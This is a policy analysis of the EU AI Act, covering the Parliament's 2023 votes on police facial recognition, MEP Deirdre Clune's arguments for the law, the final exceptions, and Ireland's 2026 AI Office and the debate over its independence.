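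Karen Melchior, a Danish member of Renew Europe, argued that police already had effective tools that did not infringe fundamental rights. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, asked Schwab whether he knew of people in Russia whom police had dragged out of the metro after cameras recognised them. He pointed out that those arrests also had a basis in criminal law. Schwab replied that the EPP did not want Europe to become like Russia or China, and his colleague Javier Zarzalejos complained that opponents used China to silence legitimate concerns about security. Both had a point about the tone, but Lagodinsky's argument does not depend on anyone's present intentions. The scope of an exception for serious crime depends on the criminal law of the country using it, and later governments would inherit the cameras.

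Scanning a crowd for one person can also produce mostly false alerts, even with quite accurate software. Suppose that 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, one of them is on the list, and the software wrongly matches one face in a thousand. Police will get about 100 false alerts and at most one correct one. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens' group, told the Parliament that up to 99 per cent of those flagged were innocent, which is about the proportion in this example. Officers can check each alert against the photograph, and better software reduces the errors, but a search for a single child still means checking the faces of thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything.

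The Parliament rejected the amendments on 14 June. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023), in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, reported a vote of 335 to 235 for the ban, and of 327 to 233 against an EPP recital on the benefits of live identification in extraordinary circumstances. The exception for missing children lost more narrowly, by 300 votes to 268. The EPP had only 177 members, so at least 91 of those 268 votes came from outside the group, and Schwab was right that support for this exception reached well beyond it.

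Clune's position is harder to establish. Ten of the sixteen EPP members who spoke in the June debate argued for exceptions. The other six, including Clune and Voss, did not, although Voss had addressed police use of biometrics in the group's press release a month earlier. Clune's silence on the issue may reflect a division of labour, because policing belonged to the civil liberties committee and she negotiated in the other committee. It is not evidence that she disagreed with her group.

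Her votes do not settle the question either. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) shows that she backed the committees' whole text on 11 May, including the live ban, but so did Lenaers and Didier. The document does not cover the separate vote on biometrics. Only ten members voted against the ban in that vote, and 29 EPP members took part in the final vote that day, so most of the group probably supported the ban or abstained. For the plenary, HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists several votes on Article 5, which contains the bans, but without members' names. Newstalk's *EU Parliament votes in favour of regulating AI* (2023) reported that four Irish members abstained on the law as a whole and the rest voted for it.

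Clune's opinion can't be inferred from her party's place in the Irish government either. The government wanted facial recognition for the police, and Connolly (2023), in *ICCL welcomes AI Act vote in European Parliament*, called the June vote a significant blow to its plans. Yet Andrews, whose party Fianna Fáil governed with Clune's party, Fine Gael, told the Parliament that he was "fundamentally opposed" to the technology. A reasonable but unconfirmed guess is that Clune followed the EPP line, as a negotiator for the group usually would.

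Negotiators added exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification during the trilogues. The member states had wanted exceptions from the start, and Article 5 of the final Act contains them.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live use by police | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned | Banned, with three exceptions |
| Suspects in serious crime | Arrest-warrant offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years | No live use | Sixteen listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
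| Permission for live use | Judge or independent authority, afterwards if urgent | Not applicable | The same, but police must apply within 24 hours if urgent |
| "Post" use by police | Allowed as high-risk | Only for serious crime, with a court's permission | Allowed as high-risk, usually with permission from a judge or an administrative authority |

The result is much closer to the Commission's proposal, and so to the amendments that the EPP lost, than to the Parliament's June position. But the Parliament won additional safeguards. Before live use, police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in urgent cases they may register it later. If a judge or authority refuses permission after an urgent start, the police must stop at once and delete the data.

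Karen Melchior's *AI Act: safer AI and an end to mass surveillance?* credits members with closing loopholes in the Commission's proposal, so that police need a mandate and cannot track everyone indiscriminately. This gives members too much credit on live identification, because the proposal already required permission and its three exceptions remain. The claim is fairer for recordings, for which the proposal did not require permission. Police may still first identify a suspect from recordings without permission if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the crime.

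## Her case for the finished law, and how Ireland is applying it

By March 2024 Clune no longer had to bargain over the AI Act and could argue for it. She spoke in the Parliament on the 12th, the day before the final vote, gave a radio interview on the 13th and issued a statement through the EPP's Irish delegation on the 14th. The Irish Times also ran an article under her name that month, labelled an advertising feature, which means that a commercial client supplied and paid for it. The Irish Examiner ran the same text as sponsored content. Much of the article matches the party statement word for word, but the article adds her boldest claim, that other countries would have to follow the EU.

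### Safeguards and uptake

"We cannot allow AI to grow in an unrestricted and unfettered manner," Clune said in the EPP Group statement. She then listed more moderate aims: protecting users, promoting innovation and encouraging people to take up safe AI. In her speech, recorded in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), she called the Act "a historic moment" and described its "clear guardrails", then said that legal certainty and a level playing field would help Europe make breakthroughs in AI.

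In the article, Clune went further than she had in 2021, when she claimed only that a lack of trust could slow adoption. She wrote that people expect AI to be safe and that "this can be ensured by regulation". Rules can make harm less likely and make companies pay for it, but a system that has passed every check can still give a hospital a wrong answer about a patient. Nobody can properly test her claim about adoption yet, because the main high-risk duties do not start until December 2027.

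Clune also overstated one of the bans when she told the Parliament that the Act prohibited "discriminatory algorithms". The Act has no general ban on them. It prohibits certain practices, such as using biometric data to infer someone's race or religion, and requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias. A CV-screening tool that favours men may break those requirements, or equality law, without being prohibited.

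Voss was much less enthusiastic in the same debate. He said that the mood outside the "EU bubble" was not particularly good, and that the EU protected everything and everyone but missed out on some of the value that innovation creates. He did not want the EU to become the world's parking-ticket office. He said the EPP thought the Act sensible only if further measures followed, including quick guidance, sandboxes for particular industries and a great deal of help for small firms. Clune spoke for the group a few minutes later and set no such conditions, but she agreed with Voss on the importance of implementation, which she called "the crucial task".

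### On the radio

Clune went on Newstalk, an Irish radio station, in June 2023 to discuss the Parliament's first vote, and again on the day of the final vote. *New Artificial Intelligence rules adopted by the EU* (Quann, 2024) reports the later interview, in which she gave her most concrete explanation of high risk. She said a surgeon might use AI to decide how to treat a tumour, which could provide "a great solution" but could also endanger the patient. She also said an employer might screen hundreds of thousands of CVs with software that had bias built into it.

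Clune got some of the details wrong. She said companies in the high-risk category would have to engage in a code of conduct set by the regulator, but the Act's codes of conduct are voluntary and mainly meant for systems outside that category. She also said the law would ban biometric identification in public places "except for law enforcement", but the ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement. Data protection law limits what shops and stadiums can do.

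She said the police could use the technology "only in strict areas", such as child abduction and terrorism, and with a judge's approval. She left out the exception for suspects in serious crimes, which police are likely to find useful more often than the other two. Under one of the Act's recitals, its limits on police use do not bind Ireland where it has stayed outside the related EU rules on police and judicial cooperation, so Irish law matters more here than she suggested.

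Clune said that regulators would consult companies and not just stand "at arms length" from them. A small company that has never dealt with product law may then be able to call an official instead of paying a lawyer. But a regulator that regularly helps companies may find it harder to fine them. Ireland later had to decide how far to combine advising companies with enforcing the law.

### Jobs, education and investment

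Clune said in the party statement that AI was "revolutionising the world of work", but the employment problem she explained in the interview was unfair hiring. Neither her speech nor the statement proposed anything for people who might lose their jobs to AI, but Benifei, the Socialist rapporteur, told the Parliament that further legislation on AI at work should follow.

She said more about opportunity, and wanted European leaders to take "a far more active role" in promoting AI, particularly in education, healthcare and tackling climate change. In the article she also called for closer ties with industry and universities, stronger research and investment in "public digital infrastructure", but she named no programmes or sums. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, was more specific in the March debate. He said that Europe had three of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers and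 would soon acquire two more, and that the Commission would build "AI factories" around them to give start-ups computing power, data and expert help.

Her call for investment is compatible with her support for the Act, but it is also an admission that legal certainty is not enough. A start-up without computers or researchers will not compete with an American rival, however clear the rules are.

### Would the world follow?

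Clune wrote that Brussels had been the first to set limits on AI and that "the rest of the world will have to follow". For companies this is largely true. The Act applies to foreign firms that sell AI systems or models in the EU, and in the party statement she said that developers must follow its transparency rules "if they wish to continue operating in the 27 Member States". A company may also apply EU rules everywhere if maintaining two versions of a product would cost more. But it can also release a product later in Europe or leave out some features there. The article cited Meta among the companies that acknowledged regulation was necessary, but Meta later refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

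The claim is much weaker for governments, because nothing obliges them to copy the EU. Tudorache, the liberal rapporteur, told the Parliament that Europe still needed to put its "entire diplomatic and political clout" into promoting its model. Pablo Arias Echeverría, a Spanish member of Clune's own group, pointed out that Europe was competing with the United States, which he described as having no regulatory limits on innovation.

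By 2026 South Korea had come closest to following the EU's example. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January of that year, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI and requires labels on AI-generated content, but its fines are far lower than the EU's. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no penalties for companies. In the United States, Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025.

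In *Legislating in the age of AI*, McNamara wrote that the EU had set a standard the rest of the world was "yet to match". He also noted that the Commission proposed to amend the Act barely a year later, before its most significant provisions had come into force. That made the EU's law a weaker example, because a government considering a similar one could reasonably wait to see whether it worked.

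### Ireland's AI Office

None of Clune's March 2024 texts discusses Ireland's responsibilities as host to large technology companies, a noticeable omission for an Irish politician. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI, has described Ireland as "home to many of the world's leading foundational AI model providers".

Hosting companies' European headquarters gives Ireland a smaller role under the AI Act than under EU data protection law, where the Irish regulator takes the lead on those companies. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, and the 2026 omnibus centralised enforcement further, according to the Chartered Governance Institute (2026). But Ireland still has to enforce most of the other rules on its own territory.

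In the week of the vote, Caden wrote in *Pressure is on Ireland to appoint AI regulator* that the country was "up against the clock". The government decided to share the work among existing regulators and designated them on 29 July 2025, according to Lynch and Davis (2026) in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for members of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. The companies' obligations already applied directly as EU law, but the regulators still needed an Irish law to give them enforcement powers.

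That law came late but passed quickly. The government published an outline in February 2026 and the full Bill on 19 June. The Dáil began debating its 139 sections five days later, before the committee that had held hearings on the outline had published its report. The President signed the Bill on 21 July. It had passed without amendment, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). It came into operation on 31 July, two days before most of the EU Act's remaining provisions did.

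The new law set up the AI Office of Ireland, officially Oifig IS na hÉireann. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) named Paul Byrne, formerly an executive director at the Medical Council, as the Office's first chief executive. Under the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), the Office coordinates the other regulators, gives them access to technical and legal expertise and supports joint investigations. It must also promote AI innovation and teach the public about AI. It must keep a register of prohibited uses and serious incidents in an "accessible format", although the section on the register does not specify whether the public can see it.

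The individual regulators do most of the enforcement. Suppose an employer uses software to read its workers' emotions, which the EU Act bans except for medical and safety reasons. An officer from the responsible regulator can investigate and order the employer to stop. If the regulator wants a fine, it usually has to:

1. send the employer a notice of suspected non-compliance
2. refer the case to an independent adjudicator, who decides whether there was a breach and how large the fine should be
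3. ask the High Court to confirm the decision, if the employer does not appeal.

This protects companies against a careless or overzealous regulator, but it also gives a large company several opportunities to delay.

The Office may also set up one or more sandboxes. Anglo Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026) reported that Smyth presented this to the Dáil as support for start-ups and small businesses. Under the Irish law, the enterprise minister may make regulations on the practical arrangements, such as how to select applicants. The Office must involve the Data Protection Commission whenever a sandbox uses personal data.

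### The argument over independence

Critics mostly accepted that Ireland needed an AI Office but objected to its closeness to the government. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission told the Oireachtas enterprise committee that the outline of the Bill left the Office under ministerial control, although the EU AI Act requires national authorities to be independent. According to Irish Legal News' *Concerns raised over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI law*, the Commission also found that the plans provided too few resources and too little transparency. Its chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, warned against a system that "prioritises speed and industry interests over accountability".

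Opposition members made similar points in the Dáil. Paul Murphy objected to placing the Office under the enterprise department and thought the plan put industry growth before public safety, according to VideoParlament's *Paul Murphy*. Rose Conway-Walsh of Sinn Féin supported the Bill, but VideoParlament's *Rose Conway-Walsh* records that she wanted an independent office with enough staff and money, and stronger protection for workers.

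The government replied that the Office was independent by law and that the Bill was a technical measure. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, called the Office a "strong, independent institution", and Smyth told the Dáil that the Bill "neither adds to nor alters" companies' obligations. Smyth's point is correct but does not answer the critics, who objected to how Ireland had arranged its regulators. That arrangement was largely Ireland's own choice. The government's case for sharing the work among existing bodies is better, because a financial regulator already knows how banks make lending decisions and a new AI agency would have to learn.

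The law's text supports both sides. It declares the Office independent, and the minister cannot give it directions about fines or about coordinating other regulators. But the minister can give it written orders to follow government AI policy in some of its other work, and must show those orders to both houses of the Oireachtas. The minister also appoints the board, chose the first chief executive and has to approve staff numbers. The chief executive may not give an opinion on the merits of government policy when appearing before most Oireachtas committees. Such clauses are common in Irish law, but this one prevents the official who may know most about Irish AI regulation from telling those committees that the policy is mistaken.

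The Office mainly coordinates for now. These controls would matter more if it investigated companies itself, and Matheson reported that the government intended to make it an enforcement authority too. The ban on ministerial directions covers the part of the law on fines, but not the part on investigations and notices. A minister who interfered in an investigation would probably be breaching the EU Act, but it would have been safer for the Irish law to forbid this explicitly.

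The dispute continued after the law passed. In November 2026, music industry witnesses told an Oireachtas committee that people abroad saw Ireland as "light touch" on AI because it relied on technology companies, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026). James Geoghegan, a Fine Gael member of the Dáil, called one witness's remarks "fairly charged". Musicians have a dispute with AI companies over copyright, and Ireland's reputation is not evidence that its enforcement is weak. The Office had existed for less than four months, too short a time to judge it, and its first serious case against a large employer in Ireland will be better evidence.

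### Regina Doherty's warning

Clune has made no known public comment on the Irish law or on AI policy since she left the Parliament. Regina Doherty, a Fine Gael MEP for Dublin, has spoken about AI more urgently than Clune did. Finnerty (2026) reported her remarks in *EU must take action against AI, says Doherty* on 11 September 2026, the same week that a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

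Doherty asked the Commission to develop an international protocol for serious incidents involving the most advanced AI systems. She also wanted the G7, the G20 and the OECD to discuss the issue, aiming for an agreement that included the United States and China. "The technology is developing at extraordinary speed, and governments must act just as quickly," she said.

Clune had also called for "a global response to artificial intelligence" at the end of her March 2024 speech, but she saw it as one of the next steps after a European success, while Doherty was planning for an emergency that no government could handle alone. Doherty's proposal is also more realistic about other countries than Clune's article was, because it depends on persuading Washington and Beijing to agree to common rules rather than assuming they will have to adopt Europe's.
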